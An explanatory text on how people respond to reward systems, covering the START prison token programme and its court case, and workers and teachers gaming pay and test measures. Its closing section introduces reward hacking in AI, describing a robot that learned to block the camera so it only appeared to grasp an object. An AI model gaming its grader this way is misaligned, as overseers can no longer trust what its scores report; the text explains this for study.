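Subjects of a reinforcement system can also refuse to take part in it, as some prisoners did in the Special Treatment and Rehabilitative Training (START) programme. The US Bureau of Prisons opened START in September 1972 at its prison hospital in Springfield, Missouri. Several of the men it sent there sued, and prosecutors charged one with taking an officer hostage.

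The fullest account of START is *Behavior Modification Programs* (1975) by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. START was for men whom other prisons kept in long-term segregation, apart from other prisoners, because they repeatedly broke the rules. The Bureau of Prisons wanted them to behave well enough to rejoin the other prisoners in an ordinary prison.

START's selection criteria included being aggressive, manipulative and resistant to authority, and the first 21 men already had an average of about 21 written disciplinary incidents each. Norman Carlson, director of the Federal Bureau of Prisons, testified that the men had thrown food, urine and faeces at staff (House Judiciary Committee, *Behavior Modification Programs in the Federal Bureau of Prisons*, 1974). The amount of refusal at START is therefore weak evidence that ordinary token economies provoke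 as much.

### The levels

For the first week, a new prisoner had little more than he had in segregation: a few basic belongings, two showers and two hours of exercise. If he then said he wanted to take part, he could start to earn more. Every day, staff rated him acceptable or unacceptable in 12 areas, from hygiene and conduct to work and recreation, and used the ratings to decide whether it counted as a "good day". Good days moved him up the levels. He also earned points for acceptable behaviour and could exchange them for goods.

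On levels II to VI, a man could be out of his cell for six and a half hours a day, including three hours' work in a brush factory. The top levels added a daily shower and evening recreation with television. Pay rose from 21 to 31 cents an hour. When a man finished the programme, staff recommended restoring all the "good time" (time off his sentence) he had lost through misconduct.

The first four columns of the table give the rules as GAO reported them. The last column, calculated from those rules, shows the longest delay in promotion that a single bad day could cause.

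| Level | Good days needed | Unbroken run needed | Monthly spending limit | Longest delay from one bad day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 20 | None | $5 | 1 day |
| II | 25 | None | $10 | 1 day |
| III | 30 | None | $15 | 1 day |
| IV | 30 | 7 in the last 10 | $20 | 5 days |
| V | 30 | 10 in the last 15 | $25 | 6 days |
| VI | 30 | 14 in the last 20 | $30 | 9 days |
| VII | 30 | 20 in the last 25 | $35 | 16 days |

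The good days add up to 195. With the orientation week, a man needed at least 202 days, or about six and a half months, to reach level VIII and be able to transfer out. Staff expected this to take eight or nine months, which left room for roughly 40 to 70 bad days.

Because the programme required unbroken runs of good days, a late refusal could delay a man by weeks. If a man on level VII had 25 good days and then refused to work on day 26, he would have the 30 good days he needed by day 31. But he also needed 20 good days in a row within the last 25 days, and only 19 days of his earlier run would still fall in that period. He would have to build a new run, and would finish on day 46 instead of day 30. Staff could also demote a man for a flagrant violation. If this man, five good days short of finishing, had to start level VI again, he would need at least 60 more.

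A man on level I lost only a day by refusing, and the unit was too small to house the levels separately. Men on the lower levels shouted abuse at men on higher levels and urged them to fight the programme, and the higher-level men often reacted. If staff marked a man down for reacting, he could lose as many as 16 days because of shouting from someone who had little to lose. Staff covered the door windows of some cells for as long as six weeks to stop the occupants from disturbing the others.

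### What the 23 men did

GAO listed what happened to everyone the Bureau sent to START.

| Outcome | Men |
|---|---|
| Completed the programme | 7 |
| On upper levels at closure, so the Bureau counted them as completing | 3 |
| Removed as disruptive (three of them also non-participants) | 5 |
| Still not taking part at closure | 1 |
| Removed after a hostage incident | 1 |
| Removed as unsuitable | 3 |
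| Removed as psychotic | 2 |
| Released to state authorities | 1 |

At least seven of the 23 men therefore resisted openly. Carlson told Congress that ten of 19 participants, or 53 per cent, had succeeded. The success rate falls to 43 per cent if all 23 men are included, and to 30 per cent if the three promoted because of the closure no longer count as successes.

By August 1974, according to START's former manager, six of the ten men who finished the programme had adjusted acceptably to wherever they went next. The other four were back in long-term segregation, though two of them had first coped for six months. About a quarter of the men who entered START had therefore finished it and stayed out of trouble for at least a few months.

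That may be a good result for men with such records. The manager pointed out that almost every other technique had failed with them. But GAO complained that the Bureau had set no definite goals and had no comparison group. Carlson said most of the men prisons had referred but the Bureau had not selected were still in segregation. This is a poor comparison because the Bureau had turned most of them down for not meeting its criteria, so they may already have differed from the men it chose.

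Some of the ten may have behaved well only to get out of Springfield. The four relapses don't prove this, because even a man who never pretended may slip back if good behaviour earns him less after he leaves. The men at Draper began to slip back once their points stopped.

Prisoners who refused to take part stayed in their cells almost all the time, with two hours of recreation a week and a few minutes to fetch each meal. But START's staff said they would transfer a non-participant after a year. The four non-participants spent 11 to 14 months there, and the seven men who completed the programme spent seven to 14. Refusal could therefore get a man out of Springfield almost as fast as cooperation, although he would not regain his good time or a place among the other prisoners.

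Wexler saw a similar problem in hospitals. If patients know that a ward will eventually give free meals and beds to those who fail under a token economy, they have a reason to keep failing until it does.

START held several men for long periods after they had met its requirements, because the warden of an ordinary prison had to agree to take each man and some refused. A man on level II who saw a graduate still waiting for his transfer had good reason to wonder whether cooperating to earn 195 good days was worth the trouble.

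### Clonce v. Richardson

Several prisoners challenged START in federal district court, some of them without lawyers at first. Public defenders and the American Civil Liberties Union's National Prison Project later represented them. In *Clonce v. Richardson*, Judge Oliver (1974) set out the facts both sides agreed on. The Bureau had not told the men that it was considering them for START, or given them a chance to object. During orientation they could have a Bible and a hometown newspaper, but not Marxist writings, books on Chicano rights or magazines such as *Ebony*. Muslims had no access to a Muslim religious leader. Staff judged the men's progress by monitoring what they all did and said.

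The prisoners wanted the court to rule that the Bureau could not send them to START without a hearing, and that they could withdraw at any time without penalty. They also argued that START violated their rights to privacy and to freedom of religion, speech and association, and that it subjected them to unwarranted searches and to cruel and unusual punishment.

The government replied that it had to take privileges away so that the men could earn them back, and that their complaints about losing them showed that the privileges were good incentives. Wexler called this a legal Catch 22, since a prisoner would have a right only to whatever he did not ask for. The government was probably right that the men wanted these privileges, but that does not settle whether it could take them away.

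The court appointed three experts on the recommendation of both sides, including Nathan Azrin, who had started the token economy at Anna with Ayllon. One report was generally favourable to START and another was generally unfavourable. The third expert approved of the design of such programmes but insisted that they should be voluntary. Oliver did not say which expert held which view.

In February 1974, while the lawyers were still submitting their arguments, Carlson told the court that START would close by 1 March. The Bureau sent the remaining men back to the prisons they had come from. Oliver then dismissed most of the case as moot, meaning there was no longer a live dispute to decide. No one was left in START to withdraw from it, and a court would have to judge any future programme on its own facts. He therefore never decided whether a prisoner may refuse to take part.

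Oliver did rule on the missing hearings, because Carlson had said that the Bureau would go on using behaviour modification and the same dispute could easily arise again. The government argued that the men had lost nothing, since they were already in segregation. Oliver disagreed, and it made no difference to him that the Bureau called the programme treatment. A man in START had to take part in an intensive programme to regain ordinary privileges, and nobody could lawfully have required that of him in segregation.

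The court ruled that the Bureau must give a prisoner a hearing before forcing him into a programme like START that greatly changes the conditions of his confinement. The hearing had to meet at least the standard that the Supreme Court had set a month earlier, in *Wolff v. McDonnell*, for prisoners facing disciplinary confinement. Under the rules the Bureau then adopted for disciplinary cases, a prisoner could answer the charges, call witnesses, present documents and have a staff member represent him.

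Such a hearing would help someone whom the Bureau had chosen by mistake. The criteria excluded overtly psychotic men, for example, yet two of the 23 turned out to be psychotic, and one of them spent six months in START. A hearing would do much less for a man who met every criterion but did not want to go.

### Why the Bureau closed START

The Bureau said it closed START because too few prisoners were eligible. It had expected to have 30 to 35 men in the programme at a time, but never had more than 15 by GAO's count, and referrals fell to three in six months. Each man cost about $46 a day, compared with $21 for the average prisoner at Springfield. These figures could have justified closing the programme even if nobody had resisted it.

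GAO was not fully convinced. The Bureau also ran a control unit for long-term segregation at its Marion penitentiary in Illinois, and that unit held 43 men in February 1974. GAO found no real difference between the written criteria for the unit and those for START. The official who selected men for START agreed, but said that he also looked for signs of abnormal behaviour, such as a suicide attempt. The Justice Department blamed strict entry requirements, and added that many men were in segregation at their own request, as 82 out of 344 were in one survey. The shortage was therefore real, but depended partly on whom the Bureau chose to admit.

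Opposition may have contributed to START's closure. Wexler notes that the Bureau also mentioned "widespread misunderstanding" of the programme when it announced the closure. Oliver received more letters about these cases than about all the others he had handled in 12 years. Organisations had prompted many of the letters, and most of the writers did not believe Carlson's assurance that the Bureau never used psychosurgery or electric shocks to change behaviour. Oliver remarked that prison administrators often change their practices voluntarily once a lawsuit has established the facts.

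The timing fits either explanation, and both could be true. If the controversy made wardens reluctant to refer men to Springfield, it would have helped cause the shortage. Letters between the wardens and the Bureau in 1973 might show whether it did. Without such evidence, nobody can say that the prisoners' resistance closed START.

Long-term segregation continued after the closure. Marion had opened its control unit after a work stoppage in July 1972, which ended with 115 prisoners in segregation. By February 1974 the unit had held 134 men, 51 of them for no recorded reason other than the stoppage. The unit had no levels and few goals. Men simply had to behave for about a year, and some told GAO they did not know what staff expected of them. A court eventually ordered the release of 32 of the men who had stopped work, because 16 months in the unit was out of proportion to what they had done.

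GAO thought START's rules were closer to the Bureau's policy than Marion's were. A unit for disruptive young men at El Reno, Oklahoma, also used good days, and a man who earned every one could leave in under five months. Eight men had completed the programme by August 1974, and none had done anything to warrant a return. This is encouraging evidence that a system of levels can work with prisoners like these, but it is tentative because the unit had been open for only a year.

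### Whether START was behaviour modification

Critics thought START revealed the real purpose of behaviour modification. In *Institutional Behavior Modification as a Fraud and Sham* (1975), Edward Opton argued that prisons and mental hospitals are in a constant struggle for power with their inmates, and that the language of treatment disguises it. He called START a draconian form of "the hole", or solitary confinement. Ayllon had written that START's deprivations were not standard practice in behaviour modification. Opton replied that the theory's only test of a method is whether it works, so nothing in it rules such deprivations out. This is a fair point, but it applies equally to other techniques, including drugs and surgery, whose users must also get their ethics from elsewhere.

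In *Singling Out Behavior Modification for Legal Regulation* (1975), Israel Goldiamond defended behaviour modification by pointing out that people with no training in it had committed many of the abuses critics blamed on it. He had visited Patuxent, a Maryland institution that critics often cited, and found nobody there trained in operant methods. This defence fits START less well, since a psychologist with a doctorate managed the unit and its officers had a behaviour modification manual.

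Goldiamond made a stronger argument when he warned that laws aimed only at behaviour modification would miss the same practices under other names. Every psychiatric institution gives patients more privileges as they improve, whatever theory its staff believe in. Marion did not call its control unit behaviour modification, and prisoners there knew less about how to get out than the men in START did.

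### A say in the rules

The patients at Patton who protested about paying for meals had no more choice about their scheme than the men at Springfield. Clinicians who ran token economies found that patients seemed to resist less when they negotiated a contract with staff or had a say in the rules. This is plausible because people who help set the terms can object to the worst ones before the scheme begins.

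Wexler describes a successful agreement of this kind at Nevada State Hospital. A 33-year-old woman with severe depression was very overweight, and she and her therapist both thought her weight was a major reason she felt worthless. Diets had failed. They agreed that she would earn tokens for losing weight and could spend them only on renting a private room. She had told staff that the worst moment of her day was undressing in front of the five other women in her dormitory. She lost the weight permanently, her depression lifted and she left hospital. This is only one case, but she had little reason to resist a scheme that helped her do something she already wanted to do.

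Patients can also help run a scheme. In a system devised by the psychologist George Fairweather, groups of patients recommended how much money and how many passes each member should get. But staff sometimes promoted or demoted a whole group, so a patient could lose money because of what someone else had done.

Being able to leave a programme may matter as much as having a say in it. Men at Draper could usually leave their token economy within days, whereas a man who refused START could expect a year in his cell. Draper had much less open conflict, but its men were also much less troublesome to begin with, so the difference can't be attributed to their being able to leave.

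A contract does not always give the subject a say. In *The Effects of a DRO and Self-Monitoring Program on Prisoners*, each man in the Italian prison received a contract at the start, but it described a procedure that others had already designed. He would have known from it what to expect, whereas some of the men at Marion did not know what to expect.

Comparisons between programmes cannot show how much negotiation helps, because staff who are willing to negotiate may also be kinder in other ways. Researchers could test this better by offering two groups of patients the same rewards for the same tasks and letting only one group negotiate the details. If that group complained less and worked as much, the negotiation would probably be the reason.

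### What a hospital may charge for

Law can also strengthen a patient's position by limiting what staff can withhold. In *Wyatt v. Stickney* (1972), a federal court in Alabama listed what psychiatric hospitals had to provide as a constitutional minimum. Wexler worked out what the list would mean for token economies. Patients had a right to nutritious meals, a comfortable bed, a locker or closet, a chair, and screens or curtains for privacy. They could also have visitors, wear their own clothes, attend religious services, go outdoors regularly and watch television in the day room.

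Under these rules, Patton could not have charged for dinner, and Anna could not have sold its patients bed screens or the use of a locked cabinet. The court also banned hospitals from making patients do maintenance work, and required them to pay the minimum wage to anyone who volunteered for it. That would have ruled out much of the work for which Anna paid tokens. None of the Alabama hospitals seems to have had a token economy, so the court did not consider these effects directly. The case was still under appeal when Wexler wrote.

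Many behaviour therapists were alarmed. They argued that apathetic patients would work only for basic comforts, and would otherwise stagnate on the back wards. The woman in Nevada is an awkward case for the court's approach, because a free curtain around her bed might have removed her reason to earn a private room. One therapist gamed the rule on meals by putting all the courses through a blender and serving the mush free. It was as nutritious as the court required, but patients who wanted normal food still had to pay tokens for it.

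Wexler doubted that basic comforts were necessary as rewards. Fairweather's system gave patients food, beds and recreation free, and was at least as good at returning long-stay patients to the community. Some patients would also work for unusual rewards, such as a chance to feed kittens or to have their eggs soft-boiled instead of hard-boiled. Patients have no legal right to such extras, so a hospital could offer them to a patient who had not agreed to treatment, and a patient who turned them down would keep everything the hospital owed him.

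Consent is harder to arrange when the rewards are basic goods such as food. A hospital might ask patients to agree to earn their meals instead of getting them free. If a patient can withdraw at any time, he can get free meals again by asking, so the tokens motivate him much less. If he can't withdraw, he may go hungry under an agreement he no longer accepts. Wexler left that question open. The court in *Clonce v. Richardson* did not answer it either, because START closed before the court could decide whether prisoners were free to withdraw from the programme.

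## How employees game performance pay

Performance pay, such as a machinist's piece rate, a salesperson's commission or a bonus for hitting a target, depends on measured results. Unlike the men the Bureau of Prisons sent to START, most employees agree to the terms of their pay and can resign if they dislike them, but many still game those terms. Companies usually keep detailed records of output and money, so researchers can sometimes work out what the gaming costs.

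### Working below capacity

In 1944 the American sociologist Donald Roy took a job as a drill operator in a machine shop that paid by the piece, and he recorded his output during his roughly eleven months there. In *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop* (1952), he reported that the machinists held back output every day in several ways.

The shop paid by the piece but guaranteed each man 85 cents an hour, however little he produced. On easy jobs the men could have earned far more than that, but they stopped at about $1.25 an hour because they expected the company to re-time the job and cut the price per piece if anyone earned more. When the price was so low that hard work would earn them barely more than the guarantee, they idled and took the 85 cents.

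Suppose a man can make parts worth $2 an hour on an easy job. If he limits himself to an average of $1.25 an hour, or $10 for an eight-hour shift, he can stop after five hours. Working flat out would earn him $16, but if the company then halved the price per part, the same effort would earn him only $8 a day, less than the $10 he used to make in five hours. On a hard job where his best effort is worth 80 cents an hour, he gets 85 cents whether he tries or not, so working harder gains him nothing.

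The idling was gaming in the ordinary sense, since the men collected pay for work they did not do. Stopping at $1.25 was different because it lowered their measured performance. The men gave up money in the short run to keep the company from lowering the price it paid for the work. They had to cooperate, because one fast worker could have shown the company how much more the men could produce and led it to lower the price for everyone.

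Roy describes only one shop, but he did the work himself, so he had a better idea than an outside observer of how fast a man could go. An engineer with a stopwatch would have been timing men who had good reason to work slowly while he watched.

An employer can keep workers from holding back output by promising never to cut piece rates, if the workers believe the promise. It can also base targets on results that employees did not know would count. Kuhn and Yu (2021), in *Kinks as Goals*, studied a Chinese menswear company that set each shop's monthly target for 2016 at its sales in the same month of 2015. The company announced this only after 2015 had ended, so staff could not have held back sales to get an easier target. This method works best once, because staff who expect the company to repeat it have a reason to sell less in the current year.

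### Moving sales between quarters

Software companies often pay salespeople a commission rate that rises with the amount they sell in a quarter. *Sales "bunching" and high-powered commission rates* (2013) gives a typical scale, from 2 per cent for someone who sells $100,000 to 25 per cent for someone who sells $8 million. Companies want to encourage their best salespeople to keep selling, but a salesperson can also reach the higher rates by moving sales from one quarter to another.

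Suppose a salesperson's commission is 2 per cent on the first $1 million of sales in a quarter and 10 per cent on anything above that. The table shows what the salesperson earns from the same customers over two quarters.

| What the salesperson does | First-quarter sales | Second-quarter sales | Total commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closes each deal when it is ready | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $40,000 |
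| Delays half of the first quarter's sales | $500,000 | $1,500,000 | $80,000 |
| Does the same, but gives a $25,000 discount for the delay | $500,000 | $1,475,000 | $77,500 |

The discount costs the salesperson only $2,500. The company receives $25,000 less from its customers and pays $37,500 more in commission, so it is $62,500 worse off and has sold no extra software.

Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, measured gaming of this kind at a leading software vendor. According to Kwak (2014), in *The Cost of Comp Plans*, the data covered 412 salespeople and nearly 8,000 deals over seven years, with an average deal of about $350,000. For each deal, Larkin calculated how much more or less the salesperson would have earned by closing it a quarter earlier or later, then estimated how much extra discount the salesperson had given to close it in the quarter when they would earn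 the most.

About 75 per cent of the sales came on the last day of a quarter. Salespeople gave significantly bigger discounts in quarters when closing the deal earned them more. This cost the vendor 6 to 8 per cent of its revenue, roughly as much as it paid in commissions.

A reader with 25 years in the industry told Kwak that managers were more to blame than salespeople. Managers chase quarterly figures and have to approve large discounts, and customers have learned to wait for the end of the quarter. This may well explain much of the last-minute rush, but it explains less well why the size of the discount depended on what each salesperson stood to gain, unless the managers approving the discounts stood to gain in the same quarters.

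Larkin's figure is the cost of the discounts, so it leaves out any extra effort that the rising rates produced. Kwak, who used to work in the industry, points out that the plan could still be worth having if it made salespeople work much harder. Kwak also suspects that experienced salespeople would assume that any new plan was a pay cut, and that the resulting resentment and resignations could cost more than the gaming. Managers have said they need the high rates to keep their best salespeople.

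Harikesh Nair and Sanjog Misra modelled what one company's salespeople would do under different pay schemes, and concluded that removing sales quotas would raise profits (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2011). The company introduced a plan without quotas at the start of 2009. Revenue rose by 9 per cent, or about $1 million a month, and the salespeople liked the new plan. A general rise in demand is unlikely to explain the increase, because the United States was in recession at the time.

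Behavioural economists had suggested that people would work harder to keep a bonus than to earn one, so a company should pay the bonus in advance and take it back from anyone who misses the target. Pierce, in *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, tested this at 294 car dealerships, a randomly chosen group of which received their bonuses in advance. Paying the same amounts in advance reduced sales by an estimated 5 per cent, a loss of $45 million in revenue over four months. Pierce's explanation is that fear of losing the money also strengthens the incentive to game the target.

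Salespeople also game pay systems in ways other than timing. Gardner, Wong and Butler (2025), in *How Salespeople Game the System*, interviewed people in several industries and identified eight kinds of gaming, including the use of fake customers and false data.

### Winning the attendance award

People sometimes game even small rewards. One of five plants run by an industrial laundry company in the American Midwest introduced an attendance award. According to SHRM, an association of human-resources managers, employees qualified if they had no unexcused absences that month and were never more than five minutes late. The plant manager recognised them at a monthly meeting, where the previous winner drew one name from a hat for a $75 gift card. The chance of winning was about one in 15, so a perfect month was worth about $5, plus the recognition.

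Gubler, Larkin and Pierce (2016), in *Motivational Spillovers from Awards*, compared changes in attendance and output at this plant with those at the other four. Employees who had often been late became more punctual, as the manager had hoped, but slipped back once they could no longer win that month's award. They also used sick days to stay eligible.

An employee who arrives ten minutes late is out of that month's draw, but if she calls in sick, the absence counts as excused and she stays in. The award therefore gives her a reason to miss the whole shift when she wakes up late. Once she has been late, she has nothing more to lose until the next month, much like a man on the lowest level at START.

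The award also did harm among employees who had no need to game it. After the award began, those whose attendance had been above average became 8 per cent less efficient at their daily laundry work, which the award did not cover. Those who had always come on time also began to arrive late more often in months when they had lost eligibility. Gubler and colleagues think these employees found it unfair that the company now rewarded others for what they themselves had long done without reward.

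That explanation is plausible, but the plant's records could not show what anyone felt. Because the plant chose to introduce the award, something else that changed there at about the same time might also have contributed, though it would have had to affect the most reliable employees in particular. Reinforcement alone does not explain the result well, since the award offered these employees something extra for what they already did and took nothing away.

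Overall, the plant lost 1.4 per cent of its daily productivity, according to PsyPost's *Employee recognition programs can reduce firm-level productivity* (2016). The attendance sheet alone would have shown an improvement. The company ended the award after a little less than a year, but not because of the lost productivity. Senior executives thought the company should not reward people for what it expected of them anyway, as *the dark side of employee awards* (2013) reports.

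### Choosing when to report a trainee

From 1983 the US government paid for job training under the Job Training Partnership Act. Local agencies that met their performance standards received extra money. The most important standard in the early years was the share of trainees who had a job on the day they formally left the programme, and the agencies had some freedom to choose that day. *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (Courty and Marschke, 2004) studied how the agencies used that freedom.

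An agency had up to 90 days after training ended to report a trainee's result. It did best by immediately reporting trainees who had jobs and waiting to see whether the others found work. If a jobless trainee found a job on day 40, the agency reported him that day, before he could lose it. If he was still out of work on day 90, it had to report a failure. Waiting to report an employed trainee was risky, since about a quarter of trainees with a job on their reporting date no longer had the same job three months later.

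In a chapter of *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011), Courty and Marschke estimate that this timing raised the reported employment rate from 47.0 to 58.3 per cent, without requiring anyone to learn more or find a better job.

At the end of the financial year, agencies also had to decide what to do with jobless trainees whose 90 days had not run out. Suppose an agency needs a rate of 60 per cent to win its award. It has already reported 100 trainees and has 20 jobless ones left. The table shows the best choice in three situations.

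| Trainees with jobs among the 100 already reported | Jobless trainees to report now | Final rate for the year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | All 20 | 62.5% | It wins the award and carries no failures forward |
| 65 | 8 | 60.2% | It wins the award and carries 12 trainees forward |
| 55 | All 20 | 45.8% | It has already missed the award, and next year starts clean |

Courty and Marschke found in the records that agencies far above or far below the standard reported their jobless trainees sooner than agencies near it.

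Courty and Marschke found signs that shuffling dates harmed trainees, as well as making the government pay for misleading statistics. Agencies were more likely to cut training short in June, the last month of their year, and people who trained in June gained less in later earnings. Agencies that manipulated dates more also had less effect on their trainees' earnings. Poor management might explain that second finding, but it would not explain why June was worse than other months.

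The government responded by replacing the measures taken when trainees left with measures taken at a later follow-up date, and by dropping a cost measure that had encouraged quick placements over longer training. Some agencies then seem to have given former trainees help, such as transport allowances, to keep them in work until the follow-up. This may have been useful to the trainees, though spending the money on training might have done more good. Courty describes the programme's history as a loop in which managers learn to game a measure, officials find out and revise it, and managers start again.

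Officials who reward performance on a measure need to know when it stops tracking the true goal. In *A General Test of Gaming*, Courty and Marschke propose comparing how closely the measure tracks that goal before and after it is rewarded. For example, suppose job training agencies with higher employment rates used to produce larger gains for trainees. If that link weakens once agencies are paid for their employment rates, managers have probably found ways to raise the rates without helping trainees. Courty and Marschke's data from a public organisation were consistent with gaming. The test requires an independent record of the true goal, which officials often lack.

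### Changing the pupils' answers

Employees can also falsify the record. In 1996 the Chicago public schools made standardised tests much more important. Schools with low reading scores went on probation and could be reorganised, and pupils in some grades had to reach a minimum score to move up. Teachers received no bonus for good results, but they had reason to fear bad ones, and some had access to the answer sheets.

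Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Rotten Apples*, tried to estimate how often teachers or administrators cheated. They had every answer given by pupils in grades 3 to 7 between 1993 and 2000, but they didn't have the paper forms and so couldn't check for erasures. Instead, they looked for classes where both the test scores and the answers were unusual.

A teacher who changes her pupils' answers raises their scores without teaching them anything, so the gain should disappear the next year. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class by how much its scores rose, then ranked the same pupils by their gains a year later. Their index is *g*² + (1 − *h*)², where *g* is the class's rank in the first year and *h* is its rank in the next, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A class that ranks at 0.95 and then 0.10 gets 1.71. A class with an excellent teacher might rank at 0.95 and then make ordinary progress, at 0.50,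 which gives 1.15.

For the answers, they combined four signs of tampering:

- a block of identical answers from many pupils that would be very unlikely by chance
- unusually similar answers across the whole test
- very similar answers to some questions but not to others
- pupils who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong

In one class, more than half of the pupils gave the same answers to nine difficult questions in a row near the end of the test. The class gained an average of 1.7 school years that year, compared with 0.9 for all classes, and its scores then fell. Only the pupils with the suspicious block of answers had the huge gain and the later fall.

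Some honest classes will have both suspicious scores and suspicious answers by chance, so Jacob and Levitt subtracted the number they would expect. Let *N* be the number of classes, *s* the share of honest classes with suspicious scores, *a* the share with suspicious answers, and *B* the number of classes with both. The estimated number of cheating classes is *B* − *N* × *s* × *a*. For example, if 5 per cent of 1,000 honest classes had suspicious scores and 5 per cent had suspicious answers, two or three would have both by chance. If 15 classes had both, about 12 would probably be cheating. Jacob and Levitt estimated *s* and *a* from classes only a little unusual on the other measure, where they expected few cheats.

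Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt concluded that serious cheating by teachers occurred in at least 4 to 5 per cent of classes each year, or about 200 classes. To see how many cheats they were missing, they altered answers themselves and ran their detection method on the results. When they crudely changed six answers for half of a class, they caught a little over half of the cases. When they simulated more modest cheating by changing three answers for a quarter of a class, they caught fewer than 4 per cent.

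The method could also wrongly flag honest teachers. In the simulations, one very good teacher's pupils improved as much as if someone had changed six answers for half the class. That teacher had less than a 3 per cent chance of being flagged. The chance was nearly 40 per cent for an extraordinary teacher, whose pupils made gains seen in about one class in 1,000. A school should therefore treat a suspicious result as a reason to investigate rather than as proof of cheating.

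Teachers cheated more when they had more to gain or could cheat more easily. After 1996, cheating rose sharply in classes with many low-achieving pupils, but not in average or better classes. It was less common in classes where two grades took different tests at the same time, which makes tampering harder, and in classes with more pupils whose scores did not count. It was most common in the third grade, the only grade in which teachers could give the test to their own pupils.

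In 2002 the school system invited Jacob and Levitt to help choose classes for a closely supervised retest, which also tested their method. NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?* (2003) reports that 117 classes took part. Scores in the suspected classes fell by more than a full school year. Classes with large gains but normal answer patterns kept their gains and improved slightly in reading. The retest cleared some excellent teachers and exposed likely cheats, and the school system then investigated 29 cases.

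### Looking busy

Some employers measure activity rather than results, for example with software that records how often someone types or moves the mouse. In 2024 the American bank Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees over allegations that they had simulated keyboard activity to appear to be working. A cheap device can keep a mouse moving all day. Even a hard-working employee may want one, because they would otherwise look idle while spending an hour reading a contract.

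In 2026 some employees did something similar by maximising their use of artificial intelligence (AI) to impress managers and colleagues, as *What is Tokenmaxxing* describes (Mousicos, 2026). Some employers encouraged staff to use AI as much as possible, and Amazon ranked its employees' use on a leaderboard. AI companies measure use in tokens, which are short pieces of text unrelated to the tokens in a token economy.

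Padding a token count takes almost no effort, since an employee can set an AI program to work on something nobody needs. But the employer pays for every token, so padding costs much more than a device that moves a mouse. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June, Amazon had scrapped its leaderboard, and Meta, Uber and AT&T were limiting how much AI their staff could use. ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) says costs had risen without a similar rise in productivity. At the end of October, Amazon was still warning employees not to pad their AI use, according to WOAI's *Amazon Warns Their Workers to Stop "Tokenmaxxing"* (2026).

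These reports show that employers thought padding was a problem, but don't estimate how many employees did it. Heavy use alone is poor evidence of padding. TechRadar's *Microsoft cracks down on employee AI use* reports that some Microsoft employees spent between $10,000 and $28,000 a month on AI, while the median was $300, but some of the heaviest users may have been doing very valuable work. A spending cap stops the waste but also limits those users, and a manager still has to look at what someone produced to know whether it was worth the money.

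### Keeping the measures secret

To reduce gaming, an employer might try not telling employees exactly how a measure affects their pay. *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (2018), by the economists Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer, uses a mathematical model to show when this would help. In the model, an employee has two tasks and knows which is easier for him. His employer wants him to do both but does not know which he finds easier. If the employer announces how much each task will count, the employee can put too much effort into the easier one.

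Suppose a caretaker can do 11 units of cleaning or 10 units of repairs in an hour, and works for 100 hours. If each unit pays $1, he earns $1,100 by only cleaning and $1,050 by splitting his time equally, so he only cleans. Now suppose the employer pays $2 a unit for one of the tasks and nothing for the other, and tosses a coin at the end of the month to decide which. He then earns either $2,200 or nothing if he only cleans, and either $1,100 or $1,000 if he splits his time. Only cleaning still pays $50 more on average, but most people would give that up to avoid an even chance of earning nothing.

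Keeping the weights secret therefore works on people who dislike risk, but the employer has to pay them more because their pay is uncertain. Someone who doesn't mind risk will go on cleaning. Ederer and colleagues found that secrecy is most useful when the employer badly needs both tasks done. An employee who finds out the weights in advance can still game them as before.

This is a theoretical result, not a workplace test. It also covers only the choice between tasks, so secret weights would not stop a teacher from changing answers if higher scores always help. Some employees would also object. The men in Marion's control unit complained that they did not know what staff expected of them, and employees with rent to cover may feel much the same about pay that depends on a coin toss.

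Employers can reduce gaming by combining measures that offset each other's faults, giving less weight to the worst ones, and adding bonuses based on a superior's judgement. Heckman and colleagues' book describes a study of car-dealership managers whose employers did all three. A superior can notice gaming that a formula doesn't detect. But like teachers and attendants, he may also become more generous to people who are pleasant to him or who make trouble when he says no.

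### When output rose anyway

Performance pay can produce real work even where people game it. Kuhn and Yu found good evidence of this in Chinese clothing shops, where customers bought on the spot and staff could therefore hardly move sales from one month to the next. Each employee received a bonus worth about 3.5 per cent of average monthly pay if the shop reached its monthly target, and the commission rate rose at the target and at two higher levels. Average sales on the last day of the month were higher when one of these levels was within reach.

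The software salespeople also had rising commission rates, but they could ask a customer to sign in January instead of December. A company thinking about such a scheme should therefore find out how easily its staff can change the date of a sale.

Jacob's 2005 study, summarised in a book by Heckman and colleagues, found that achievement in mathematics and reading rose sharply in Chicago after the 1996 reforms. Teachers also placed more pupils in special education, held more back before the grades that mattered, and spent less time on science and social studies. Cheating in 5 per cent of classes would inflate the average, but could explain a large rise only if the gains in those classes were enormous. If each of those classes gained an extra school year by cheating, the average would rise by only a twentieth of a school year. Some of the improvement was probably real, though pupils may have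 learned less in other subjects as a result.

Koning and Heinrich (2013) studied job-placement services as the government moved from paying providers partly for results to paying them only for results. Providers picked easier clients and gamed the contracts in other ways, but this had little effect on the programme's outcomes. The new contracts seem to have got more of the readily employable clients into jobs, but the jobs did not last longer. Similarly, a British scheme that gave bonuses to job-centre teams increased placements but made little difference to the measures of quality.

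## Specification gaming in AI compared with the human cases

Some Chicago teachers changed their pupils' answers because their schools' futures depended on the scores. An AI system can also learn to raise a score without doing what the score is meant to measure. Researchers call this specification gaming or reward hacking.

Specification gaming arises mainly in reinforcement learning, which in computing means training a program by scoring what it does. A model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the numbers inside the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score is therefore a reinforcer in Skinner's sense. The grader can be a person, a set of automatic tests, or a second model that predicts how people would rate an answer.

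*Learning from human preferences* (OpenAI, 2017) describes an early example. People compared short clips of a robot trying to grasp an object and chose the better attempts. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Similarly, someone who pulls a blanket over tangled sheets can make a bed look made to an attendant in the doorway. The researchers fixed the robot's behavior by adding lines to the picture to make depth easier to judge.

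### Coding agents in 2025 and 2026

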